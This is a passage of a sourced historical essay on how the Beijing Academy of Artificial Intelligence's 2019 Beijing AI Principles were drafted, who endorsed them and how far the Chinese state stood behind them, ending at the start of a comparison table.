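# The Beijing AI Principles of 2019: Origins and Drafting

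## The founding of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the Beijing AI Principles in Beijing on 25 May 2019. Of the fifteen short principles, seven concern the research and development of artificial intelligence, three its use and five its governance. Their Chinese title, 人工智能北京共识, uses the word for "consensus". In the release note to the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, BAAI named Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as the lead drafter and said that it had led the release itself.

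BAAI was then barely six months old. It came out of a chain of national and municipal government plans, and AI ethics was already a goal at both levels.

### From the national plan to the city's plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Most of the plan's targets concerned the size of China's AI industries over roughly the next fifteen years, but some concerned rules. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from Stanford's DigiChina project, quotes one of the goals for 2025: "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems". The plan also called for China to be able to assess and control the security of AI by that year.

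National plans of this kind usually give a direction but few concrete steps, leaving ministries and local governments to work out the details. The 2017 plan encouraged them to build local "AI industry clusters". Beijing was an obvious place for one because it already had the country's two best-known universities and many of its AI companies.

The city responded with the Zhiyuan Action Plan. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) dates both the plan and the new institute to Wednesday 14 November 2018, during an international technology transfer convention. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy*, lists the science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor of Beijing, Chen Jining, as witnesses to the founding.

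Xu Qiang, the head of the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission, described four tasks for the plan, which DigiChina summarised:

- Create an open AI ecosystem in Beijing, with an open-source platform that draws on public data, programming frameworks and computing infrastructure.
- Build a high-level joint laboratory to address "core basic ethics questions", carry out collaborative research and promote home-grown innovation.
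- Find, bring together and train elite AI researchers.
- Make Beijing a global hub through cooperation among companies, universities and other institutions, and through international AI summits.

It is hard to tell how important the ethics task was in 2018. DigiChina found no major public document behind the plan, so outsiders have little beyond Xu's summary to go on. Xinhua's account of Xu's description, published the day after the launch, included joint laboratories but not ethics. BAAI's first two joint laboratories worked on other subjects. The one with the computer-vision company Megvii studied image perception, and the one with the online retailer JD.com studied dialogue systems. BAAI eventually housed its ethics work in a separate research centre.

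### Founders, money and leadership

Accounts of who founded BAAI differ mainly in the level of government they credit. DigiChina credits the science ministry and the Beijing city government. The Beijing Municipal Government's website credits the city's science commission and Haidian, the north-western district that is home to Peking University and Tsinghua University. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of the researcher Jeff Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, names the same two founders and adds that the science ministry gave its support.

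The narrower version fits better with the known funding. At an event in about April 2019, covered by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the commission's deputy director, Zhang Guanglian, said that the commission had provided 340 million yuan (roughly 50 million US dollars) for 2018 and 2019. Haidian contributed office space and help with recruitment policy. Zhang also said that the city would next seek support from the science ministry and other departments so that BAAI could take on national research projects. The city therefore still had to ask for that part of the ministry's help five months after the founding. BAAI looks like a municipal institute with the ministry's approval, a weaker tie than "established by the science ministry" suggests.

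Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reports that at a BAAI conference on 31 October 2019, the vice minister of science and technology, Li Meng, cited the governance principles that an expert committee of the ministry had published that June as the expression of China's attitude to responsible AI. It was BAAI's dean who brought up the Beijing AI Principles, and he described them as a "Beijing" approach (北京方案). This contrast is another hint, though not a strong one, because each man was speaking for his own institution.

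BAAI is a non-profit that the city classes as a "new-type research and development institution", a category for which the municipal government had issued trial rules in 2018. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences came before it in this category.

Huang Tiejun, who headed the computer science department at Peking University, was BAAI's dean from the first day. Zhang Hongjiang, a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, chaired the board. The carmaker XPeng, on whose board he also sits, dates his term from December 2018 to July 2023 in *Dr. HongJiang Zhang*. He therefore became chairman a few weeks after the unveiling, and Huang is the only officer Deng mentions in reporting the ceremony. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, served as a vice dean. By the autumn of 2019 BAAI also had an academic advisory committee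 of seven scientists under Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China. Its foreign members included John Hopcroft, a Turing Award winner, and Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley.

### The founding partners

DigiChina names eight backers: three academic institutions (the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Tsinghua University) and five companies (Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Megvii and Meituan-Dianping). The list does not include Alibaba or Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies.

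BAAI's own pages do not settle whether Alibaba and Tencent had some part in the founding. In a profile on a Tsinghua careers site, BAAI describes its founding members only as leading AI companies, Chinese universities and research institutes, without naming them. The next best source is a Huanqiu report from about April 2019, which covers an event that BAAI itself hosted. It lists the same five companies and two universities as DigiChina, with neither Alibaba nor Tencent among them. ChinAI gives a shorter list, also without them. All three lists are open-ended ("including", "such as" or the Chinese equivalent), so a minor partner could be missing. But it would be odd for three separate writers to leave out two such famous companies and keep Megvii.

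Geography probably explains why Alibaba and Tencent were not among BAAI's founders. The five founding companies all had their headquarters in Beijing, while Alibaba is based in Hangzhou and Tencent in Shenzhen. ChinAI lists Tencent as a partner of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed research body in Shenzhen. Press reports of the principles' launch mention both companies, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names them as members of an industry league that joined in the release, not as founders of BAAI.

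### What the institute did at first

BAAI began mostly as a funder and convener. By January 2020 it had announced four research areas, which DigiChina lists as the mathematical foundations of AI, machine learning, the architecture of intelligent systems and their chips, and the search and extraction of information. Huang had named a fifth, natural language understanding, at the October conference. BAAI also had two centres. Tang Jie ran the Center for Open Data Research, which was to set standards for open data and build a platform for sharing it. Zeng Yi ran the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety.

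The largest programme was the Zhiyuan Scholars Plan, which aimed to take in 300 of China's leading AI researchers over three years. ChinAI puts the funding at about 71,000 US dollars a year for each scholar, so supporting all 300 would have cost about 21 million dollars a year. Scholars received the money as a lump sum and had unusual freedom to decide how to spend it and which technical route to follow. They could choose any project not on BAAI's unpublished list of excluded topics.

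DigiChina counted 65 scholars in January 2020, 47 of them established researchers and 18 younger ones. Only four worked in the private sector. Huang had already given the number as 69 at the end of October, so DigiChina was probably working from a slightly older announcement. On either count, BAAI had missed its target of 100 for 2019. It seems to have stayed below 100, since the Beijing Municipal Government reported 94 part-time scholars on BAAI's research team about three years after the founding.

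BAAI set up joint laboratories with companies. The first was with Megvii, and its first product was Objects365, a dataset for training software to recognise everyday objects. It contained more than 600,000 photographs in which people had marked some ten million objects in 365 categories. BAAI presented it as the largest dataset of its kind in the world.

Jeff Ding criticized BAAI in ChinAI in November 2019. Ding pointed out that the paper on Objects365 was a Megvii paper, with Megvii's chief scientist as the supervising author, and that BAAI was listed as one of three sources of funding. Ding also asked why Megvii and JD.com would not simply work with Tsinghua or another university. Ding's self-described "cynical take" was that BAAI's role was largely public relations, a way to let officials feel involved in AI. Ding explicitly exempted BAAI's work on ethics and safety from this criticism.

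BAAI's own rules support part of this. Research results from a joint laboratory belonged entirely to the organisation that did the work, even if BAAI had paid for it, so Megvii's name on the paper is unsurprising. It is harder to tell whether the money led to anything that would not have happened anyway, and in 2019 there was little evidence that it did. Huang later defended BAAI in an interview that appears in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), saying that its task is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

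BAAI's later work is a better answer to Ding. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three Chinese scientists, places BAAI among the first organisations in China to develop large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. BAAI's WuDao model had more than a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and by about the end of 2021 BAAI employed more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers. Ding's exception has held up less well, since Logogram judges that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research".

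By 2026 BAAI was an established developer of AI models, chaired by Huang, and it published a paper in *Nature* that February, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026) reports that the institute released four AI agents at its June conference, including a system for diagnosing heart disease from scans, which its president, Wang Zhongyuan, presented.

### When the ethics centre began

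DigiChina attributes the release of the Beijing AI Principles to the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, not just to BAAI. If that is right, the centre existed by 25 May 2019. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng* lists Zeng Yi as the centre's founding director, but uses its later name, the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. Neither source gives a founding date.

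The other evidence narrows the period but doesn't establish the exact day. Huanqiu's long report from about April 2019 covers BAAI's scholars, laboratories, funding and plans but doesn't mention an ethics centre. The omission proves little because the event was about the scholars and laboratories, though a centre that was already running would have been easy to mention. The centre certainly existed by 31 October, when Huang told the conference that BAAI had set it up and issued the principles. Huang mentioned both in one sentence, in that order, without giving dates.

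BAAI most likely created the ethics centre in the spring of 2019, at the launch of the principles or shortly before, but a joint announcement on 25 May remains unconfirmed. Huang's pairing of the two makes a joint announcement plausible, and the timing would fit. However, BAAI's release note on the principles does not mention a new centre and identifies Zeng only by the post at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Xinhua's list of the bodies that unveiled the principles includes BAAI but not the centre. BAAI publicly unveiled its other centre, for open data, with a plaque at the October conference, and none of these accounts mentions a similar ceremony for the ethics centre. DigiChina's analysts, writing eight months after the launch, may also have credited the centre in hindsight.

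On that reading, the centre was at most a few weeks old when the principles came out. It could have given them an institutional home, but most of the drafting probably happened elsewhere.

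## Zeng Yi's part in the drafting

If most of the drafting happened outside BAAI's ethics centre, it was most likely done at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works. No minutes or early drafts appear to be public. The evidence consists of what Zeng wrote and taught beforehand, a few short statements about authorship, and the timetable of a government committee he sat on that spring.

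### Zeng's career

Zeng's main research is on brain-inspired AI, which models software on the structure of the brain. He leads work on the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes as an architecture of spiking neural networks. The artificial neurons in these networks communicate in short pulses, roughly as nerve cells do. The long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Zeng was therefore already trying to build AGI when he came to AI ethics, and the Beijing AI Principles later singled out the risks of such systems.

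He was also interested in what people might owe to machines. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* summarises a lecture in which Zeng told students that the film *Artificial Intelligence* had influenced his whole career. In the film, scientists model the human brain to build a machine with emotions. Zeng also said that a philosopher's question about humanity's responsibilities towards AI had stayed with him.

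In the summer of 2018 Zeng's university, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, began a course called "Philosophy and Ethics of AI". Zeng said in an interview with the journal *National Science Review* (Jia, *Yi Zeng: promoting good governance of artificial intelligence*, 2020) that more than 80 per cent of the students came from engineering schools. He said he taught engineers because almost none of them had any training in ethics. In medicine, he said, contact with patients had prepared the way for ethical rules, and AI had no equivalent.

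From 2018 to 2020 Zeng was also a fellow at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. His task was to analyse the world's AI principles and work out how to build them into the life cycle of AI models and services. According to ANSO (2025), an alliance of science organisations, as of November 2025 Zeng directed the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the CAS Institute of Automation and was dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as director of a Beijing laboratory for "safe AI and superalignment".

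### The survey of December 2018

In December 2018, a month after BAAI's founding, Zeng and two colleagues at the institute released *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018), a comparison of existing AI principles. The paper and its accompanying website are both known as LAIP. The paper is the best evidence of what Zeng thought before the drafting.

The authors collected 27 sets of principles. Thirteen came from academia and non-profit groups, four from governments and ten from industry, including Google, Microsoft and Sony. They admitted a set only if it dealt with AI in general and listed its points item by item, and they left out technical standards and older rules for robots. From each set they took mostly the titles of the principles, with some of the explanatory text where a title was unclear on its own. They then measured how much ground each set covered:

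1. They settled on ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI together with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans).
2. They picked keywords for each topic by hand. For safety these included "validation", "verification" and "human control".
3. They searched for related words with word2vec, a method that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, according to the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Theirs came from Google and had learned from news articles. The similarity of two words with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
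4. They ranked the candidates by similarity and read down the list to the first word that clearly meant something else. They dropped all the words below that point, then added some phrases by hand. "Fairness" brought in "unfair", for example.
5. They counted a topic as covered if any word on its list appeared in the set even once. A set's coverage was its share of the ten topics.

Adding the related words considerably increased the number of topics found. One set of principles covered all ten. The software company SAP came tenth for the number of keywords but joint fourteenth for topics, because it wrote a lot about privacy and safety but nothing about sharing, accountability or AGI. Companies wrote more about collaboration than other groups did, and less about security and privacy. Governments wrote more about security, but significantly less than academia about accountability.

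The differences between groups are the weakest part of the paper. Two of the four government sets came from the same Japanese ministry, so the government group consists of Japan, a committee of Britain's House of Lords and a European advisory group. There are also thirty possible comparisons across ten topics and three pairs of groups, and one or two would look significant by chance at the 5 per cent threshold the authors used. They report no correction for this.

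Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that counting words can mislead. "Race" can mean an arms race or a person's ethnicity, and "self-improvement" is a danger of AI systems in one set of principles and a duty of researchers in another. They also warned that a missing topic may only reflect a different emphasis. Zeng's later slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, suggest that the ten topics were also too coarse. By October 2020 the collection had grown to at least 76 sets, and none covered more than 70 per cent of the finer topics used by then.

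Two details in the paper matter more to the origins of the Beijing text than the rankings do. Only one of the 27 sets was Chinese, and it came from Zeng's own institute, so whoever compiled the list knew that China had almost nothing on it. According to the acknowledgements, a research centre of the science ministry funded the work under a project on the social ethics of AI. The ministry was therefore paying for Zeng's work on AI principles before BAAI released any, but this does not mean that it commissioned the Beijing text.

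### From the survey to the Beijing text

LAIP ended with three recommendations, and each has a counterpart among the fifteen principles.

| LAIP, December 2018 | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 |
|---|---|
| Academia and industry should give more weight to safety. | "Control Risks": make AI systems more robust, reliable and controllable. |
| Principles should include long-term strategic design for AGI and superintelligence. | "Long-term Planning": keep researching the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and consider "strategic designs" that keep AI beneficial. |
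| Design should move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" and consider humans and future AI together. | "Harmony and Cooperation": build a broad system of governance with the philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis". |

The match on safety proves little because safety was already a standard subject in such documents, and almost any drafter in 2019 would have included it.

The clause on long-term planning is much better evidence of Zeng's influence. Zeng and colleagues had found that most existing sets of principles left out AGI and superintelligence, so including them was a choice. The wording is also close, as both texts combine "long-term" planning with "strategic" design. Chinese policy was not an obvious source for the idea either. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese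 technical experts to the late 2010s, but finds that they first appeared significantly in policy in 2021. Zeng has continued to address the subject since, signing a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023 and briefing the UN Security Council on such risks.

"Harmony" is a looser match. LAIP proposed harmony between humans and AI, treating both as "cognitive living systems", while the clause in the Beijing text is about cooperation among disciplines, organisations and regions, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng also linked harmony to cooperation at the launch, when he told China Daily that he hoped organisations, institutions and countries would cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". He has given it a wider meaning elsewhere. Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a UN panel, reports in an essay for the British foundation Nesta that Zeng explained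 "optimising symbiosis" as the Chinese idea of harmony, in which all forms of life evolve together and do not compete. In his slides, Zeng traced the idea to Confucius and applied it to families, to countries, and to humans and AI.

A possible fourth match is the Beijing text's call for implementation "through the whole life cycle" of AI research, development and application, which is close to the stated purpose of Zeng's Berggruen fellowship. But the institute's profile mentions his post at BAAI, so somebody wrote or updated it after he took that post and could have borrowed the phrase from the principles.

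All of this is inferred from similar wording, and no participant has described using LAIP to write the text. The drafters could have used it, since a month before the launch the LAIP website let users compare sets of principles by keyword, topic and paragraph, as the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) explains. But the survey's main conclusion is slight evidence against the inference. Zeng and colleagues wanted to link the existing sets into one framework instead of adopting any of them, yet five months later Zeng had led the writing of another. He addressed this in the 2020 slides, saying that sets of principles "complete each other" and should not compete.

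### The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles

The only Chinese entry in the survey was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP) of 2018, hosted on the website of Zeng's research group. LAIP credits HAIP only to the "HAIP Initiative" and does not mention that Zeng led it, although the paper's third recommendation amounts to a case for HAIP's approach. HAIP covered eight of the ten topics and tied for seventh place, but it ranked only sixteenth on keywords because it went into little detail.

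Heath (2020), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, writes that Zeng led HAIP, which aimed at harmony between humans and AI through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. Under HAIP, AI should have privacy and humans should not show bias against it. Heath was summarising a paper by Gal, so this account is two steps removed from the original and can be used to compare ideas but not wording.

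The Beijing text is far more conventional on those ideas. Its privacy clause covers "human privacy", along with human dignity, freedom and rights. Its clause on bias covers discrimination by AI systems but not prejudice against them. AI "should serve humanity", which is the human-centred position that LAIP had proposed moving beyond. The text keeps the word "harmony" from HAIP but leaves out the protections for AI.

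Zeng may have judged that a text seeking endorsement from universities and companies had to leave such ideas out, or other drafters may have objected. No evidence favours either explanation. He had not given up the ideas, and in 2023 his centre published the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which describe an imagined society of humans, animals, plants and AI. In 2020, Zeng's slides classified the Beijing AI Principles under "AI for Sustainable Development" and gave "Harmonious AI" a separate heading.

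### Who wrote the text

Zeng led the drafting, probably with others. The statements on authorship are consistent with this, but they are short and several come from people close to him. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence release note calls Zeng "lead drafter" and credits him with having "led the development of the principles". The copy with this wording is on the website of the centre he directs at the CAS Institute of Automation, so the description is partly his own.

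Outside observers described Zeng as one of a group of drafters. Less than three weeks after the launch, TechNode (2019), an English-language news site on Chinese technology, called him "one of the key authors" and attributed the text to "a team with a good track record". Gal calls him "one of the drafters". Neither names anyone else. These descriptions do not contradict the release note, because a lead drafter normally works with others.

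The introduction to Jia's interview is harder to interpret. It says that Zeng "jointly led the drafting" of both the Beijing AI Principles and the National Governance Principles, the eight principles that an expert committee of the science ministry published on 17 June 2019. This could mean that someone else also led the Beijing drafting. More likely, the phrase is a compromise to cover both documents, and "jointly" fits the committee's text better. The Leverhulme Centre describes Zeng as leading the work on the Beijing text and as "one of the main drafters" of the national one.

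No co-drafter is on record by name. Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu, who wrote LAIP with Zeng, are the obvious candidates, and Lu was still writing with him in 2025, when both signed *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, is another possibility. Nothing beyond their positions connects any of the three to the drafting. BAAI had eminent foreign advisers by the autumn of 2019, but there is no sign that they worked on the principles. The documented foreign influence came through reading, since 26 of the 27 sets of principles in LAIP were from outside China.

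Gal is also the only writer to mention a consultation. Gal writes in the Nesta essay that BAAI drafted the text "in a multi-stakeholder consultative process", with the science ministry's backing. Gal knew the subject well and had Zeng's explanation of a phrase in the text, so the claim deserves some weight. But the essay gives no dates, participants or method, and Gal uses the same words to describe the drafting of an industry pledge that month. The word "consensus" in the Chinese title does little to support the claim, because it could just as easily refer to the institutions that endorsed the finished text as to people who discussed a draft.

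Some later accounts also confuse the institutions involved. A Chinese review of AI ethics, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, credits BAAI researchers with a survey of more than 20 sets of principles. The number and the method suggest that this survey is LAIP. If so, the credit is wrong, because LAIP lists its authors' affiliations as the CAS Institute of Automation, the CAS university and the Berggruen center, and does not mention BAAI.

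### The science ministry's committee

While the Beijing text was being drafted, Zeng and Huang were also working on national principles. Both sat on the seven-member National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, under the science ministry. According to New America, the committee's chairman, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said the ministry set it up in March 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) gives February instead. Xue is the better authority, and March also fits the committee's first meeting, which lecture slides from TU Wien date to 26 March.

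The other members were Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii. JD.com and Megvii were BAAI's first two partners in joint laboratories, so four of the seven members came from BAAI or these partners. The TU Wien slides also list the vice minister, Li Meng, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee at the first meeting.

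The two projects ran at nearly the same time. BAAI released its text 60 days after the committee first met. In May the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the committee was drafting principles, and it published them 23 days after BAAI's release. *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) says that the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought opinions from many parties. BAAI's release note contains no similar account of its method.

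Two people worked on both projects, so either text could have influenced the other. The national text's commitment to "human-machine harmony" is closer to HAIP than anything in the Beijing text. Zeng is the likely source, though "harmony" is also a common word in Chinese official language.

The overlap also makes it hard to believe that the ministry was unaware of the Beijing text, since the lead drafter and the head of the institute releasing it were both on the committee advising the ministry on the same subject. This does not show that the ministry approved the text. TechNode thought approval "very likely", but offered no evidence beyond the ministry's support for BAAI.

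The Beijing principles came out more than three weeks before the national ones, but Zeng later made them sound like a local application of the national text. He told Jia in 2020 that the ministry had chosen 11 pilot zones to work on local versions of AI governance principles and rules, and that Beijing, the first of them, had been working on the technical basis for the national principles and had released its own through BAAI.

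## The launch in May 2019 and the institutions that endorsed the text

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented the Beijing AI Principles in Beijing on Saturday 25 May 2019. Its release note has captions for three photographs: one of the release, one of the signing of the endorsement, and one of Zeng Yi explaining the "design and details" of the principles. No programme, guest list or copy of the signed page appears to be public.

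Zeng told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that the text reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and that only global coordination could produce AI that benefits both humanity and nature. An English version served the aim of dialogue. According to TechNode, few people outside China knew what Baidu and Tencent had said about AI ethics, because their representatives had mostly spoken in Chinese to domestic audiences. But all the endorsers named at the launch were Chinese.

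Xinhua mistakenly called Zeng "BAAI director". Huang Tiejun was BAAI's dean, and *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes Zeng only as the leader of BAAI's ethics research centre. The reporter may have shortened "director of BAAI's ethics centre", in which case the mistake is weak evidence that the centre already existed on the weekend of the launch.

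### Why some sources give 28 May

TechNode and New America both date the release to 28 May, the date on the web publication of the text. A writer working from the website would naturally have taken this for the launch date. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) could mislead in the same way, since it is dated 28 May but reports that the unveiling took place on 25 May.

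The launch took place on 25 May, not 28 May. Xinhua reported on the evening of Sunday 26 May that the unveiling had been on Saturday. BAAI's release note and a British government blog post from that July, FCDO (2019), also give 25 May.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published its own AI principles on 22 May. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for AI ethics, puts the Beijing release "just three days" later. The Beijing drafters therefore had almost no time to revise their text in response to the OECD's final version, although they could have followed the OECD's work before then.

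### The endorsers

BAAI's release note names five bodies that officially endorsed the principles on the day:

- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Institute of Computing Technology of the same academy
- the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA)

Other institutions may also have signed, because BAAI introduced the universities and institutes with "e.g." and ended the list with "etc." Xinhua lists the same four academic bodies and an unnamed "AI industrial league", but says they "jointly unveiled" the principles with BAAI, which makes them sound like co-owners of the text. The release note is more precise, because it lists separately who led the drafting, who led the release and who endorsed the result.

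Both universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had backed BAAI's founding, and Zeng and Huang each worked for one of the endorsers, so the endorsers were not independent of BAAI. The endorsements show that BAAI's partners were willing to put their names to the text, but they are poor evidence of a wider Chinese consensus, despite the title. BAAI did not explain in the note what an endorser had agreed to do.

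AITISA was the only endorser from industry. It was one of China's many industry alliances, which bring companies together with universities and local governments. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) cites a count of 190 such alliances in the AI sector in 2019, twice as many as in 2017. A government sponsor typically sets up and funds an alliance and supervises its decisions. Companies can have practical reasons to join. In Hangzhou, for example, a company must take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for some of the city's research subsidies.

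Luong and Arnold studied a different body with a similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), so their findings about its leadership may not apply to AITISA. Four central government agencies, including the science ministry, led the group that founded AIIA in October 2017. Companies made up 511 of the 567 members on its public list, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half the seats in its top tier. AIIA released its own ethics text, a draft "joint pledge" for the industry, on 31 May, six days after the launch of the Beijing AI Principles.

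AITISA's exact membership is harder to establish. MERICS lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Huawei, Qihoo 360 and Yitu as members of AIIA and AITISA together, without saying which company belonged to which alliance. Xinhua names Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as examples of the members of a league it does not identify. That league is almost certainly AITISA, since the two lists of endorsers otherwise match.

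### The claim about Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent

Many accounts give these three companies a much larger part than membership of an alliance. The claim became stronger as writers repeated it:

- BAAI's release note names AITISA and no company.
- Xinhua refers to "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent".
- Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* lists "several large companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent" among the endorsers. TechNode also counts the three as endorsers. Neither mentions an alliance.
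- Hannover Messe, the German industrial trade fair, reports on its website that the three companies "were involved in drafting the code".

The first change probably came from summarising. Digital Watch lists the academic endorsers in Xinhua's order and almost in Xinhua's words. The main difference is that it omits the league, so the members Xinhua named as examples appear as endorsers in their own right.

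The change from saying that the institutions endorsed the principles to saying that they drafted them seems to have come through *MIT Technology Review*, which Hannover Messe cites as its source. Packt Hub, a technology publisher's blog, probably used the same article, because its description of BAAI matches the magazine's nearly word for word, as an extract reposted by EISMD shows. Packt Hub wrote that the principles "have been developed in collaboration with" the two universities and the two institutes. "Collaboration" can mean anything from commenting on a draft to writing one. A writer who took it to mean writing would arrive at Hannover Messe's version without any new information about who had done the work.

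MERICS makes the most careful case that companies took part, saying that the text "resulted from a deliberation involving universities and companies" under BAAI's leadership. This fits Danit Gal's mention of a consultation in the Nesta essay, and it would have been natural for BAAI to ask its corporate partners for comments. But MERICS cites only BAAI's own page with the principles, and it doesn't name the companies. If BAAI did consult companies, Baidu is more likely to have been among them than Alibaba or Tencent, because it was one of BAAI's founding partners.

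None of the three companies appears to have publicly signed the text or stated its support. They were open about their interest in AI ethics. When Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, an international body founded by American technology companies, the Partnership issued a press release that named Baidu and set out its views. Nesta records that the chief executives of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals on AI ethics during China's annual political meetings in March 2019, two months before the launch. If the companies had wanted credit for supporting the Beijing text, they could easily have said so publicly.

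The companies may still have endorsed the principles despite this silence. A company that had agreed to the text through its alliance might have seen no need for a separate announcement, and the signed page may carry names that BAAI left out of its summary. But belonging to an alliance is not the same as signing. AIIA, for example, invited its members to comment on its own draft pledge for a month, which would have made little sense if membership already committed them to it. The evidence supports only the claim that an alliance to which the three companies belonged endorsed the principles.

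### How far the state stood behind the text

Xinhua's headline, "Beijing publishes AI ethical standards", could easily mislead foreign readers, because "Beijing" often means the Chinese government in English-language news. In the first sentence of the report, Xinhua identified the publishers as "a group of leading institutes and companies".

There is a good case for taking that sentence literally. A research institute released the principles, and a professor led the drafting. TechNode pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed them, so they did not have the leadership's full backing. The text describes itself as "proposed as an initiative", which is not how a government issues rules. The science ministry was also preparing its own text, the National Governance Principles, which MERICS calls the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time.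 The ministry would have had less need for another text three weeks later if the Beijing principles had already been the government's position.

The clause on AGI and superintelligence also offers some support, because it suggests the drafters could go beyond the official agenda of the time.

BAAI's own status supports the argument for a larger state role, since DigiChina calls it a "Chinese government–backed organization". The endorsers were hardly private bodies either. Two of the five belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the State Council, although TechNode reported that the State Council itself had not endorsed the text. The industry endorsement came through a kind of alliance that usually has a government sponsor. TechNode also called the principles "the first public sector declaration" of their kind from China, and Gal counts them among three sets of documents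 written in a "formal, government-endorsed capacity".

Some of the language was also official. The opening paragraph says that the principles should support "a community of common destiny", a phrase that MERICS identifies as part of a political project to promote the party-state's interests abroad. The phrase shows that the drafters wanted the text to fit official language, but Chinese institutions could adopt such phrases without being told to.

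It is much less clear how much approval the text received. TechNode's guess that the science ministry "very likely" approved it is reasonable, given the ministry's ties to BAAI, Zeng and Huang. Hannover Messe says that the ministry and the city "commissioned" the code, but gives no evidence. The *Technology Review* extract says only that the two backed BAAI. The ministry had helped to pay for Zeng's earlier survey of AI principles, so it could conceivably have commissioned the text, but no known document or participant confirms that it did.

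*Technology Review* suggested that the text "might signal a willingness from Beijing to rethink how it uses the technology", and CMS, an international law firm, repeated the suggestion. That interpretation holds only if the government backed the principles in some way. If the ministry merely allowed their publication, they are better evidence of what a group of scientists wanted than of what the government intended.

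MERICS argues that debate on AI ethics in China takes place "within the strict limits of the party-state's goals and interests". Scholars and companies can disagree and influence policy inside those limits, and MERICS warns against seeing all academic work as an instrument of the state. But everyone involved knows that political security comes first. Companies have another reason to be cautious, because the government is often a major customer. On this view, a ministry would rarely need to correct a text like the Beijing AI Principles, because its writers would already have avoided anything unacceptable.

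This is probably the best account of the setting, and it explains how the text could be the sincere work of researchers and still pose no challenge to the state. But it is hard to test on this document, because MERICS argues from the whole field, including the use of AI to monitor Uighurs in Xinjiang, and gives no example of a clause that the Beijing drafters softened or left out for political reasons. Earlier drafts could show whether they did.

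Evidence about approval would have to come from elsewhere, such as a ministry notice, correspondence with BAAI or a participant's account of the clearance process. A guest list from the launch would also help, because neither Xinhua nor BAAI's release note mentions a government official there, whereas the science minister and the mayor of Beijing both attended BAAI's founding. The two launch reports are short and could have omitted a guest, but Chinese reports seldom leave out a minister. It is safest to say that the principles came from publicly funded institutions with close ties to the ministry, and that nobody has shown that the ministry formally approved them.

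## The fifteen principles compared with other texts of 2019

The Beijing AI Principles fit on a single page. The preamble concerns the future of "the whole society, all mankind, and the environment", and the three groups of principles follow it.

| Group | Principle | Content |
|---|---|---|
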